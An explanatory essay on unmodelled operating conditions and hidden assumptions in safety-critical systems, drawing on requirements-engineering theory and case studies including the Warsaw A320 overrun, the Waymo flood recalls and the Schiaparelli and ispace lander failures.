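# Unmodelled operating conditions and hidden assumptions in safety-critical systems

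## Models, environments and assumptions

A safety-critical system is one whose misbehaviour can kill or injure people, or do damage on a similar scale. Examples include aircraft brakes, radiotherapy machines and driverless taxis. Engineers cannot try such a system in every situation it will meet, so they reason about it, simulate it and test it against a system model, a description of the system and its surroundings that leaves out most of the world. According to Hinchey et al. (2008), a dependable system needs an adequate formal model of the physical and human world around the computer, and its developers design the software assuming that the world conforms to that model.

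An operating condition is any state of the surroundings, the users or the system itself that can affect behaviour in use. An unmodelled condition is one that the system model omits or represents wrongly, such as a strong tailwind or an operator who has learned to skip a step. An assumption is a statement that must be true of the deployed system and its surroundings for a safety claim to carry over from the model. An assumption is hidden if the people responsible never stated it or never checked it. Testing is a weak way to find hidden assumptions, because tests that engineers derive from the system model usually omit whatever the model omits.

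"Safe" literally means free from accidents or losses, and Holloway and Johnson, in *Reducing Our Ignorance*, observe that nobody can truly claim this for a system until it has gone out of service. In practice people mean acceptably free from accidents, and what counts as acceptable varies between industries and cultures and over time. Holloway and Johnson also want designers, operators and regulators to know that the system is safe. A safety case addresses this further demand. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Daniel Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, argues that developers should produce direct evidence for such claims, since a record of having followed good practices is only as convincing as the practices are effective. Much of a safety case deals with hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm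 when the surroundings are unfavourable. An example is an aircraft rolling fast along a runway with no means of slowing down.

### The machine and its environment

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out where assumptions enter a design. Zave recalls in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood more basic matters, including what it means to refine a requirement. Their scheme separates the machine, which is the computer and software that developers build, from the environment, which is the part of the world that the machine interacts with and where people judge its effects.

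A requirement states what must be true in the environment for the system to do its job safely. For example, a radiotherapy system must deliver the prescribed dose to the prescribed place. *Engineering and Software Engineering* points out that nobody can establish this by examining the software. A specification is narrower and states what the machine must do at its own inputs and outputs.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) derives a specification for a machine that controls a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. The machine receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, but not when a visitor enters. It can also lock and unlock the barrier. Because the requirement refers to entries, it cannot serve as a specification, which may mention only events that the machine shares with the environment,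 constrain only events that the machine controls, and depend only on what has already happened. The derivation therefore relies on three facts about the turnstile: a visitor cannot enter without first pushing the barrier, the next visitor cannot push until the first has gone in, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Given those facts, the machine can meet the requirement by locking the barrier in time to prevent another push whenever the pushes so far have used up the coins.

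Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, puts the general pattern in one line. With W for the facts about the world (Jackson's own letter is E), S for the specification and R for the requirement, it reads:

W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so anyone who accepts W and S must be able to deduce R with no further knowledge of the environment. Jackson insists on entailment rather than the weaker "if W and S, then R" because that conditional could itself be another unproved claim about the world. Entailment is also useful in practice because if the deduction needs an extra fact, that fact belongs in W, where people can examine it.

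Jackson's lift example shows what happens when W is false. The requirement is that the car stop at the floor. The sensor at a floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car coasts up another 8 inches after the motor switches off. The machine therefore runs the motor until the sensor comes on, then cuts the power, and the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If brake wear lets the car coast 12 inches, it stops 3.75 inches too high and a passenger trips. The machine has met S by cutting the power when the sensor came on, but R has failed because W gives the wrong coasting distance, which a programmer could not discover by studying the code.

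To check whether W is true, Jackson recommends studying the environment carefully and reviewing descriptions of it with people who know the field. He acknowledges that this is difficult because, while a computer behaves for practical purposes as its manual describes, any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. *The engineering roles of requirements and specification* objects that the later version of the scheme separates requirements from specifications without explaining how this helps to assure that a system is valid. The objection seems fair, since the scheme shows where a missing fact would do damage but leaves finding that fact to other methods.

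W also contains different kinds of statement, some of which deserve more suspicion than others. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde distinguishes domain properties, which hold because of natural laws, from two kinds of assumption. A domain hypothesis describes the world but may not hold ("handbrakes are never used below –50°"). An expectation prescribes what somebody will do, such as a driver pressing the accelerator when wanting to start, and the machine cannot enforce it. Van Lamsweerde's running example is an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speed rises. Starting the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so a designer who treats rising engine speed as a sign that the driver wants to leave has to consider the air conditioning, even though it seems unrelated to the brakes.

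### The Warsaw overrun

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 arriving from Frankfurt with 70 people on board ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw published its findings in March 1994 in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw*.

An A320 slows down on the runway with ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wings and destroy lift), thrust reversers on the engines, and wheel brakes. Reverse thrust in the air is catastrophic, as O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements* notes in its account of the accident, so the designers made the spoilers and reversers available only on the ground. The control logic had to infer from sensor measurements whether the aircraft was on the ground. The reversers would deploy only if the shock absorbers in both main landing-gear legs had compressed, which took a load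 of at least 6,300 kg on each leg. The spoilers would extend under the same condition, or if the wheels on both legs were turning at more than 72 knots (133 km/h). The wheel brakes had a separate wheel-speed condition, for which the investigators' report gives inconsistent thresholds. The threshold is 72 knots in the report's narrative, but in its technical description it is 0.8 of a reference speed that the brake control unit computes.

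A weather front was crossing the airport as the aircraft approached. Crews ahead had reported wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, and the pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their manual allowed. Meanwhile, the wind had shifted behind them. According to flight-recorder data, the tailwind was 18 knots at touchdown, above the limit of 10. The pilot was also banking right to counter the crosswind, and the right landing gear leg touched down first. The times and distances below come from the University of Bielefeld's transcription (1996) of the full investigation text.

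| Time (UTC) | Event | Distance from runway threshold | Ground speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | Right main leg touches down | 770 m | 170 knots |
| 15:33:52 | Crew sets reverser levers to full | 1,113 m | 164 knots |
| 15:33:57 | Left main leg registers contact | 1,525 m | 154 knots |
| 15:33:59 | Spoilers reach full extension | 1,680 m | 148 knots |
| 15:34:02 | Reversers reach full power | 1,900 m | 132 knots |
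| 15:34:19 | Aircraft leaves the runway | 2,800 m | 72 knots |

For nine seconds the left shock absorber did not compress far enough to close its switch. The aircraft weighed about 58.9 tonnes, and its two legs together needed to carry only a little more than a fifth of that to close both switches, but at that speed the wings were still producing too much lift. The investigators found that both legs could carry enough load only once the airspeed had dropped to about 136 knots. By then the aircraft had travelled 755 m along the 2,800 m runway since first contact. The pilots could not override the lock-out, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after it ended. The aircraft hit an embankment 90 m beyond the runway and caught fire, and one pilot and one passenger died.

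The investigators attributed the nine-second delay to a light, banked touchdown at excessive speed. The wet runway mattered mainly afterwards, when aquaplaning (tyres losing grip on a film of water) weakened the braking, and deceleration fell by about 30% over the last 180 m. The water may also have slowed the spin-up of the wheels, on which the brakes and the alternative condition for deploying the spoilers depended. But the load on a shock absorber depends on lift, so the inference from that load would have failed on a dry runway as well.

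R required that the spoilers and reversers never deploy in flight and that they be available once the aircraft had landed. S made their deployment depend on the switches and wheel speeds. To get from S to both parts of R, the designers needed W to include two assumptions. The first was that if both legs are carrying load, the aircraft is on the ground. The second was that if the aircraft is on the ground, both legs are carrying load or, for the spoilers, both sets of wheels are turning fast. Only the first assumption held at Warsaw. According to O'Reilly, the inquiry showed that the braking software had worked as specified.

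Part of the problem is that "on the ground" has no single clear meaning. Jackson warns against assuming that an everyday word names a clear-cut fact, and asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. From 15:33:51, the Warsaw aircraft's right leg and nose wheel were on the runway, but its left leg was not yet registering contact. The crew believed the aircraft had landed, but it did not yet meet the control logic's rule for being on the ground.

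The investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions rather than the logic, because the pilots continued the landing with a tailwind well over the limit when abandoning it was justified and still possible. They listed the lock-out as a factor that affected the crew's actions, along with an operating manual that gave no method for calculating the longer landing distance at the higher speed. The Warsaw accident is good evidence that S can hold while R fails, but much weaker evidence that the false assumption would have destroyed the aircraft on its own.

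### From a proof about a model to a claim about the real system

Jackson and Zave wrote about programs whose behaviour developers specify line by line. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys the assumptions in research on computer-controlled physical systems and gives a definition that also covers data and learned components. Its letters have different meanings from Jackson's. A lower-case w is a real system, and e is the conditions it meets in operation, such as weather, lighting, network delay or human behaviour. The letter m is the model that engineers analyse, and x is the material they used in design or verification, such as a training dataset, a calibration log or a pre-trained neural network. The letter u stands for all four together.

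An abstract guarantee, Ĝ, is a property that is true or false of the model and its data alone, so that a theorem prover can settle it without anyone touching the physical system. An operational guarantee, G, is a falsifiable statement about the real system in its environment. An assumption, A, is a statement about u, and it joins the two:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The formula means that if the model and its data satisfy the abstract guarantee, and the assumption holds for this combination of model, data, real system and conditions, then the real system has the operational guarantee in those conditions. Li and colleagues require that it be possible for an assumption to be true and possible for it to be false, which rules out "we assume the environment behaves reasonably". Their example of an assumption that involves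 all four elements is the absence of distribution shift, which means that the data a learned component receives in use follow the same distribution as the data engineers trained and calibrated it on.

The formula guarantees G only when A is true. When A is false, the system may still behave safely, by luck or because of some margin elsewhere, but the proof gives no reason to expect it. Because e is part of u, the same assumption can hold for a system one day and fail the next. The Warsaw aircraft had logged 6,721 flight cycles. Presumably nearly all of those landings were firm and level enough for the load on the legs to follow touchdown closely, and each of them would have seemed to confirm the assumption.

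### Reliability and safety

A long record of that kind is evidence of reliability, which engineers often treat as if it were safety. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, defines the two separately. Reliability is the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that makes its product for years while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

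The difference matters most for systems with many interacting parts. Leveson distinguishes component failure accidents, in which something breaks, from component interaction accidents, in which every part meets its own requirements but the combination is dangerous. Duplicating parts or making them sturdier helps prevent only the first kind. Better switches in the landing gear would not have helped at Warsaw, because the existing ones correctly detected that the left leg was carrying too little load. Leveson therefore argues in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* that engineers can assess the reliability of a single valve on its own, but not its safety, which depends on the plant it is in. She says the same is true of a software module.

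Leveson goes further, arguing that in most software-related accidents the software operates exactly as specified. This fits the Warsaw accident, but there are exceptions. Jackson blames relatively straightforward programming errors for the failures of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, so it is still worth checking code against its specification.

The two properties can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it does, because the pressure inside is higher by then. Safety requirements can also conflict with each other. For example, train doors must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency. The A320's designers faced a similar choice. A looser test for "on the ground" would have made the spoilers and reversers available to the Warsaw crew sooner, but it would have weakened the protection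 against deploying them in the air.

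## What makes an assumption hidden

A definition of "hidden" has to name a group of people, because one group can take an assumption for granted while another has never heard of it. Suppose a group relies on a safety claim, such as "this lift stops level with the floor", or answers for it. An assumption that the claim depends on is hidden from that group if the group has no statement of it, or has one that nobody has checked. The claim depends on the assumption if the argument for the claim no longer works when the assumption is false.

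*Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions* (Harel, Aßmann and colleagues, 2023) defines a hidden assumption a little differently, as a property or behaviour that would belong in a requirements document and affects development, testing or use, but that people do not fully follow up because those it affects are unaware of it. This definition covers commercial and scientific software as well as safety claims. But because it requires unawareness, it seems to leave out an assumption that everyone has read and nobody has tested. That makes it a poor fit for safety work, where a false statement in an approved document can do as much damage as a false belief that nobody wrote down.

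### Four ways an assumption can be hidden

Some assumptions never occur to anyone. Harel and colleagues imagine a traffic simulation whose designers sort objects into road users and stationary obstacles. They would probably class a house as a stationary obstacle, even though it becomes a road user when a truck is carrying it. Designers who missed this case could not have warned anybody about it. Reviewers would probably miss it too, because they tend to check what a diagram contains, and little in it helps them notice what is missing. The assumption is then hidden from developers, reviewers and regulators.

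Other assumptions are familiar to the people on a project but appear in no document. Anyone on the team would state them correctly if asked, so at first they are hidden only from outsiders, such as a buyer or an external reviewer. As people change jobs, the team loses this knowledge too. The Year 2000 problem is probably an example, since programmers who stored 1975 as "75" presumably knew that the century would end. Harel and colleagues also mention people who consider a condition, wrongly dismiss it as irrelevant and leave no record. A later reviewer cannot tell such a condition from one that nobody considered.

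An assumption can also be written down but never tested, so nobody knows whether it is true. In Jackson's lift example, the 8-inch coasting distance is stated explicitly. If nobody measures it again as the brakes wear, it can become wrong without anyone knowing, even the person who wrote the document. Readers may even trust the figure more because the document was approved, if they take approval to mean that somebody checked it.

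Finally, one group may know something that another group needs. The Mars Climate Orbiter crashed in 1999 because, in Harel and colleagues' summary, interacting software components used different units of measurement and the design assumed that they used the same ones. Each component's developers presumably knew which units it used. Similarly, customers lack information they need when a supplier has recorded a limit only in source code or internal documents that they cannot see.

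### Neighbouring ideas

A known limitation is an assumption that the people who need to know about it have been told. Harel and colleagues give the example of a cheap electronic device that its makers never designed for bright sunlight. A buyer can keep the device in the shade if there is a warning in the manual, but without one, the limitation is hidden from the buyer.

Deliberate simplifications are harder to tell apart from oversights, because a design can look the same whether its author chose to leave something out or forgot it. Harel and colleagues use a small model of bees and flowers in which average temperature varies by month. Ignoring weather changes within a month could be an oversight or a choice. The table of monthly temperatures is not enough to tell which, since another part of the program might adjust the figures, but the modeller could clear it up in one sentence. They also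 point out that unstated assumptions often make a design simpler and cheaper. A business program that stops with an error message relies on a person being there to deal with it. Leaving that reliance undocumented saves effort, but the omission is much harder to justify when the person has to prevent an injury.

If engineers estimate the probability of a rare event, such as a collision, and accept the remaining risk, a single collision does not show that they left anything out. It may still lead someone to find a bad assumption behind the estimate, for instance that two sensors fail independently. Many safety proofs use a fixed bound instead of a probability. Li and colleagues describe a proof that holds only if at most k readings are missing from every run of m sensor readings. This assumption is explicit and testable, but the proof gives no assurance once k + 1 readings are missing from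 a run.

Jackson's lift failed because of a false assumption, with no coding error, but some failures can be described either way. In 1991, truncated data made a Patriot missile defence system's measurement of time drift, and the system missed an incoming missile, with fatal consequences. Truncation looks like a programming error, but Harel and colleagues note that one can also trace the failure, in retrospect, to an assumption that operators would reset the system frequently or that incoming missiles would stay below a certain speed. With hindsight, an analyst can restate almost any bug as a broken assumption. Calling it a hidden assumption is useful only if the case for the system's safety already depended on the assumption before the failure, for example because engineers had judged the drift tolerable between resets.

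People often call all these kinds of surprise "unknown unknowns", meaning things that nobody knew they did not know. The phrase fits only assumptions that never occurred to anyone. Using it more loosely obscures the possibility that somebody knew the answer, or that a simple measurement would have supplied it.

### Where assumptions enter a design

Harel and colleagues also classify hidden assumptions by how they get into a system. Many come from the application domain. If the designers of an automated vehicle omit an existing intersection layout, they may be assuming that the vehicle will never encounter it. If they describe road lanes without mentioning width, they may be assuming that the same driving behaviour works in lanes of any width. When they write rules for city driving, they usually assume that other road users do not fly.

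The structure of a specification can add more hidden assumptions. Engineers often describe software as a state machine, a diagram of the states a system can be in and the transitions between them. Drawing a transition as a single arrow suggests that nothing can interrupt it, although a physical system may spend time between the two states. Drawing two parts of the system side by side suggests that every combination of their states is either safe or impossible. Drawing an exit arrow from a group of states suggests that the system can safely leave from any of them.

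Harel and colleagues list eight kinds of deficit for assumptions that come from the specification language. A requirement may be inexpressible in the language, unclear, unintended, concealed inside a built-in function, unspecified, implicit in the language's own rules, easy for a reader to misperceive, or fragmented across many places. If one rule requires action A after an event and another requires action B after the same event, neither determines which action comes first. The language may run the rules in the order they appear in the file, and their writer may not know that. An example of fragmentation is a vehicle whose program follows the traffic laws of countries that drive on the right, but has no single line stating that it works only there.

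Ordinary program code raises similar problems. If a programmer checks a condition in one place but not in another, a reader cannot tell whether the programmer thought the condition was always true in the second place, always false or irrelevant there, or forgot to check it. A programmer who uses a constant obviously assumes that its value is right, and less obviously that the same value suits every place that uses it.

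These categories are good prompts for a reviewer, but Harel and colleagues offer them as a blueprint and do not count how many failures each one explains. The categories also overlap; abstraction, for example, appears under domain, structure and language.

### What researchers write down

Li and colleagues surveyed the assumptions stated in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on computer-controlled physical systems. Of these, 43 concern verification (proving properties of a design), 36 control, and 25 runtime assurance (checking and correcting a system while it operates). From each paper they extracted the claims about system behaviour, the conditions supporting them, and any statement of what would happen if a condition failed. They looked for phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to" as well as the word "assume".

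This produced 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Li and colleagues developed their tags from the material, merging and splitting them until new papers fitted, and ended up with 14 assumption tags in four groups. They double-coded a sample of 10–20% to check consistency. An assumption could have several tags, so the shares below are percentages of 637 tag assignments.

| Group | Tags | Share |
|---|---|---|
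| Modelling | System abstraction; model validity; neural regularity; neural architecture | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Environment and other agents; human behaviour; faults and tampering; tools and prior information | 19.0% |
| Physical | Physical dynamics; actuator limits; starting and operating states; timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensing; perception | 8.5% |

System abstraction, which covers properties of the chosen mathematical description, accounts for 35.5%. Model validity, or how faithfully the model matches the physical system, accounts for 14.3%. The two neural tags together account for only about 4%, even though neural networks are common in such systems. Researchers more often treated the network as another smooth function than stated a neural assumption. When they did state one, it typically concerned a property fixed in training, such as a limit on how sharply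 the network's output can change with its input.

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27% of guarantee tags. Assumptions about perception, meaning how a learned component interprets its surroundings, made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety claims than of those behind claims about performance or the existence of a workable plan. This is surprising, since a missed obstacle matters most for safety. Sensing assumptions were also scarce where guarantees depended directly on measurement quality. Many safety claims held only from declared starting states, and Li and colleagues warn that later users may mistake these for general results.

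A survey of published papers cannot count assumptions that don't show up in the text, so its evidence for hidden assumptions is indirect. Some of the gaps may come from the method. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their search terms probably favoured modelling papers, that the broad abstraction tag may have absorbed assumptions about sensing and neural networks, and that page limits may explain some omissions. They also left out research on human interaction with these systems, which must partly explain why human behaviour and faults together make up only about 2% of the tags. The choice of papers less easily explains the difference between safety and performance claims, but that comparison rests on descriptive frequencies with no statistical test. The survey is decent evidence that researchers often publish safety guarantees without stating what those guarantees require of sensors and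 learned components, but it is much weaker evidence about what engineers of deployed systems know.

### Classes of omitted condition

Sorting omitted conditions by the part of the world they belong to makes failures easier to trace. Two examples in the table below come from driverless taxis. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions that at least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic.

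| Class | Example | Closest tags in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Physical surroundings | A vehicle meets an intersection layout that its designers left out | Physical dynamics; environment and other agents |
| Sensing | More readings go missing than a safety proof allows | Sensing; perception |
| Range and duration of use | A Patriot's time error grows because nobody resets the system | Model validity; starting and operating states; actuator limits |
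| Interaction and scale | A hundred robotaxis stop in traffic together | Timing; faults and tampering |
| Human behaviour | A police officer uses hand signals to keep a robotaxi stopped | Human behaviour |
| Data | A risk map prepared in advance does not match the place of use | Neural regularity; neural architecture; tools and prior information |

The table has no row for system abstraction because abstraction concerns how engineers write a model, and they can leave out any of these conditions when they write it. A condition can belong to more than one class. Heavy rain, for example, changes the road surface and can also degrade camera images. A condition's inclusion in the table does not prove that the engineers overlooked it, since they may have modelled it and chosen a bad response.

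### The San Antonio flood

That distinction matters for an accident on 20 April 2026, when a Waymo vehicle drove into a flooded road during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, and the water washed it into Salado Creek. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reported that the vehicle was empty and nobody was hurt. Waymo then recalled the automated driving systems of 3,791 vehicles.

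Waymo told the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that one of its vehicles detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" on a road with a 40 mph speed limit (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo described the defect as the possibility that its vehicles may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded, potentially impassable lane on a higher-speed road.

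According to GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*, high water had caught another Waymo in the same city about two weeks earlier, and Waymos carrying passengers had got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix. Someone at the company had therefore very probably thought of floods. On the plainest reading of Waymo's account, the software could also represent the water in some way, but it may have registered only water, with staff adding "potentially untraversable" when they reviewed the data. A model that includes floods can still get them wrong, for instance by ignoring depth or current.

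In Jackson's scheme, the requirement was presumably that the vehicle never enter water that could disable it or carry it away. If the specification was to slow down on detecting possible floodwater on a fast road, it met that requirement only with a further assumption, such as "water detected on a fast road is passable at low speed". The designers may instead have assumed that the vehicle would get a better view as it approached, in time to stop. They may also have worried that a stationary car on a fast road would be hit from behind, which would explain why the defect is specific to such roads. But if the specification required a stop and the software failed to command one, the cause was a coding error.

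Waymo's account is compatible with all of these. A false assumption about the response seems more likely than a complete failure to model flooding, but the recall report cannot confirm it. Waymo left the cause field blank, and the report gives neither the water depth nor the reason the vehicle continued. It also does not show whether engineers had written the assumption down or tested it, or whether only some staff knew of it. ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* adds that Waymo reviewed flooded-road scenarios after the event and found room for improvement. This suggests that earlier checks had missed the problem or had not led to a fix.

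The regulator's summary contains even less about the cause. In its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the software may allow a vehicle to slow and then drive into standing water. NHTSA did not mention that the vehicle had detected the water, the detail that points away from a simple sensing failure. "Standing water" is also an odd description of the San Antonio flood, since Waymo had told reporters of "an active waterway".

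NHTSA required Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy, which was still under development. Readers can infer probable weaknesses in the old software from such a description. After a later recall over freeway construction zones, for example, Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that new software recognised the zones better, prioritised them more appropriately over other hazards and reduced speed when the vehicle might be in one.

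In the meantime, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This added the assumption that the company would recognise the risk before a vehicle reached the water. A month later, a storm in Atlanta flooded roads before the National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood advisory, and a Waymo got stuck. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that such alerts were only one of its inputs. It did not answer the paper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main.

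An AJC videographer riding in a different Waymo that day said it entered a flooded road at normal speed. If this one passenger's account is right, the vehicle may not have detected the water at all. In that case, the failed assumption was about sensing, and better stopping behaviour would not have helped.

Stopping also depends on assumptions. In November 2026, a Waymo in San Francisco stopped in front of water spouting from manholes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car blocked one of the only passable lanes and worsened the traffic backup. Stopping kept the car out of the water, but it is a safe response only if nobody urgently needs the lane.

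## Sensor readings taken as facts about the world

Whether a robotaxi stops for a flood depends on what its software infers from camera, radar and lidar readings (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Each of these inferences relies on assumptions about the sensor as well as the road.

### From a reading to an estimate

A sensor responds to something physical, and its electronics turn the response into a number. A simple description of the process is:

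z = h(x) + b + v

Here x is the true quantity, h describes how an ideal sensor responds to it, b is a calibration error, v is random noise, and z is the reading. Software estimates x from z. The estimate is good only if x lies within the range the sensor can measure, the calibration error is small, the noise stays within the expected bounds and the reading is recent. Bathroom scales that stop at 150 kg show 150 for anyone heavier. If a reading arrives a tenth of a second late, a car travelling at 30 metres per second has already moved 3 metres. Software usually cannot detect either problem from the number alone.

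Because sensors also break, engineers often add a plausibility filter. It compares each reading with the value the software expects, ẑ, and accepts the reading only if the difference is within some threshold τ:

|z − ẑ| ≤ τ

A rule that attributes any reading far from the expected value to a faulty sensor assumes that the expected value is about right. Engineers sometimes also assume that a steady reading comes from a sound sensor, but a sensor that is stuck or at the end of its range can give a steady reading too. If a learned component interprets camera images before these checks, it adds its own assumptions.

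### False "landed" signals

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent in December 1999. It sent no data from the landing, so the cause remains unknown. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes the scenario that the official investigations considered most likely.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander could tip over. From a height of 40 metres, it was set to shut them off in response to a touchdown signal. But the sensors also tended to produce a brief false signal when the legs unfolded earlier in the descent. Most likely, the software registered that signal as a touchdown, still had it in memory at 40 metres, and cut the engines, so the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second (about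 80 km/h).

Engineers on the project knew about the false signal, but the written software requirements did not describe it, and the software's designers made no provision for it. The requirements called only for protection against premature touchdown signals in general. Engineers could have exposed the gap by unfolding real legs with their sensors connected to the running flight software, then continuing the simulated descent below 40 metres. Separate tests of the legs and the software could easily miss it, because the false signal was normal for the sensor and the software met its written requirements.

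Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed on 16 December 2024. They cut power to their propellers four minutes apart, at heights of 217 and 183 feet (66 and 56 metres) over a test range in Oregon, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down" because newly installed software gave a wrong altitude. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's database entry for one of the crashes, gives a matching probable cause.

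Rain's role is much less certain. Bloomberg's reporters, who had seen NTSB documents, wrote that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made their lidar more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day, and the database entry does not mention any. It is fairly clear which rule failed: the software treated a near-zero altitude reading during a landing as meaning that the drone was down. If the day was dry, the public record does not identify what caused the false reading. Either way, engineers could have run the updated software on lidar recordings from earlier flights, including flights in rain and dust, and looked for any moment when it reported a landing in mid-air. The test should include dust because Amazon later found that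 it could disturb the MK30's altitude readings in Arizona.

A prototype air taxi built by Aurora Flight Sciences crashed in Manassas, Virginia, in June 2019, with nobody on board. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* explains that during an automatic landing, the aircraft set its lift motors to idle if it detected a sudden enough change in acceleration, which normally meant an impact with the ground. Engineers had based the threshold on earlier vibration measurements, so it did not allow for stronger vibration. On this flight, in clear and calm weather, the airframe began to resonate, the shaking briefly exceeded the threshold, and the motors went to idle in the air. Shaking the whole airframe through a range of frequencies, with the flight controller mounted in its usual place, would probably have revealed the resonance.

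### A saturated sensor

Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) lost at Mars on 19 October 2016. Its gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, and its software added up those rates over time to estimate which way it was pointing. An error in the measured rate therefore stayed in the estimate after the readings returned to normal. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry's report, reconstructs the descent.

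The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung beneath it so fast that its turning rate exceeded what the gyroscopes could measure. The sensor unit raised a saturation flag, which meant that the rate was at least as high as the limit, but the software used the limit itself as the rate for as long as the flag was up. The lander was actually swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second, so its turning kept reversing direction. Because the software added up a constant rate instead, its estimate of the lander's orientation was off by about 165 degrees and showed the lander almost upside down.

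The size of the error depended on how long the flag stayed set, which the project team believed was 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, a rate that some pre-flight simulations had exceeded, 15 milliseconds of wrong arithmetic adds only about 2 degrees, while an error of 165 degrees takes more than a second to build up. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had stayed set for only 15 milliseconds.

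The swinging soon died down, but the wrong direction then spoiled the altitude. Schiaparelli's radar measured the distance r to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted it using the estimated tilt from the vertical, θ:

altitude = r × cos θ

The cosine of any angle between 90 and 180 degrees is negative, so with a radar distance of 4 km and a tilt of 165 degrees, for example, the formula gives the lander's altitude as 3.9 km below ground.

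The software did detect that the radar data and its own estimates disagreed. Its designers had assumed that the radar would cause any such disagreement, so they gave the software no way of checking whether its estimated direction was wrong. Because they had also reasoned that the lander could not land without radar, the software started using the radar distances anyway after more than five seconds of failed checks, and combined them with the wrong tilt. The resulting altitude was negative, so the software released the parachute and soon shut off the thrusters. The thrusters had fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, as ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* notes. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 540 km/h.

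The design did not account for a turning rate that stayed beyond the sensor's range long enough to matter. Nobody had listed sensor saturation as a hazard, because nobody expected such violent motion. The simulator's parachute model left out the pulsing of the canopy's area, and the inquiry found that this pulsing alone could explain the high rates. When NASA's engineers ran their more detailed model after the crash, the rates exceeded the sensor's limit in a considerable number of runs.

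Engineers could have caught the problem cheaply, without a better parachute model, by spinning the sensor unit past its limit on a turntable and timing how long its saturation flag stayed on. The project never tested the unit's saturation behaviour after delivery, and on its main electronics test bench it used the gyroscopes only for electrical and polarity checks. It had also cancelled a more expensive test, a high-altitude drop at subsonic speed, but the inquiry found that this would not have revealed the problem because parachutes behave this violently only at supersonic speeds.

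### A true reading rejected

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in April 2023 because the software discarded correct altitude data. On its way to the landing site, the lander crossed a crater rim where the ground dropped by about 3 km, and the measured altitude rose just as sharply. According to ispace (2023), this measurement differed from the software's own estimate by more than expected, so a filter classed it as a sensor fault and blocked the sensor's data from then on. Mehta points out in *Moon Monday #129* that the reading, from a laser rangefinder, was correct.

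Without the rangefinder, the lander relied only on its own altitude estimate, which reached zero when it was still about 5 km up. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then it fell.

The filter was meant to keep the lander stable if hardware failed. Engineers had estimated the altitude without allowing for a cliff on the approach, so the filter treated a large mismatch between the estimate and the sensor reading as a sensor fault. ispace had changed the landing site after its main design review in 2021, and its descent simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route. Orbiting spacecraft had already mapped the crater, and simulating the filter over a map of the new route would have exposed the problem.

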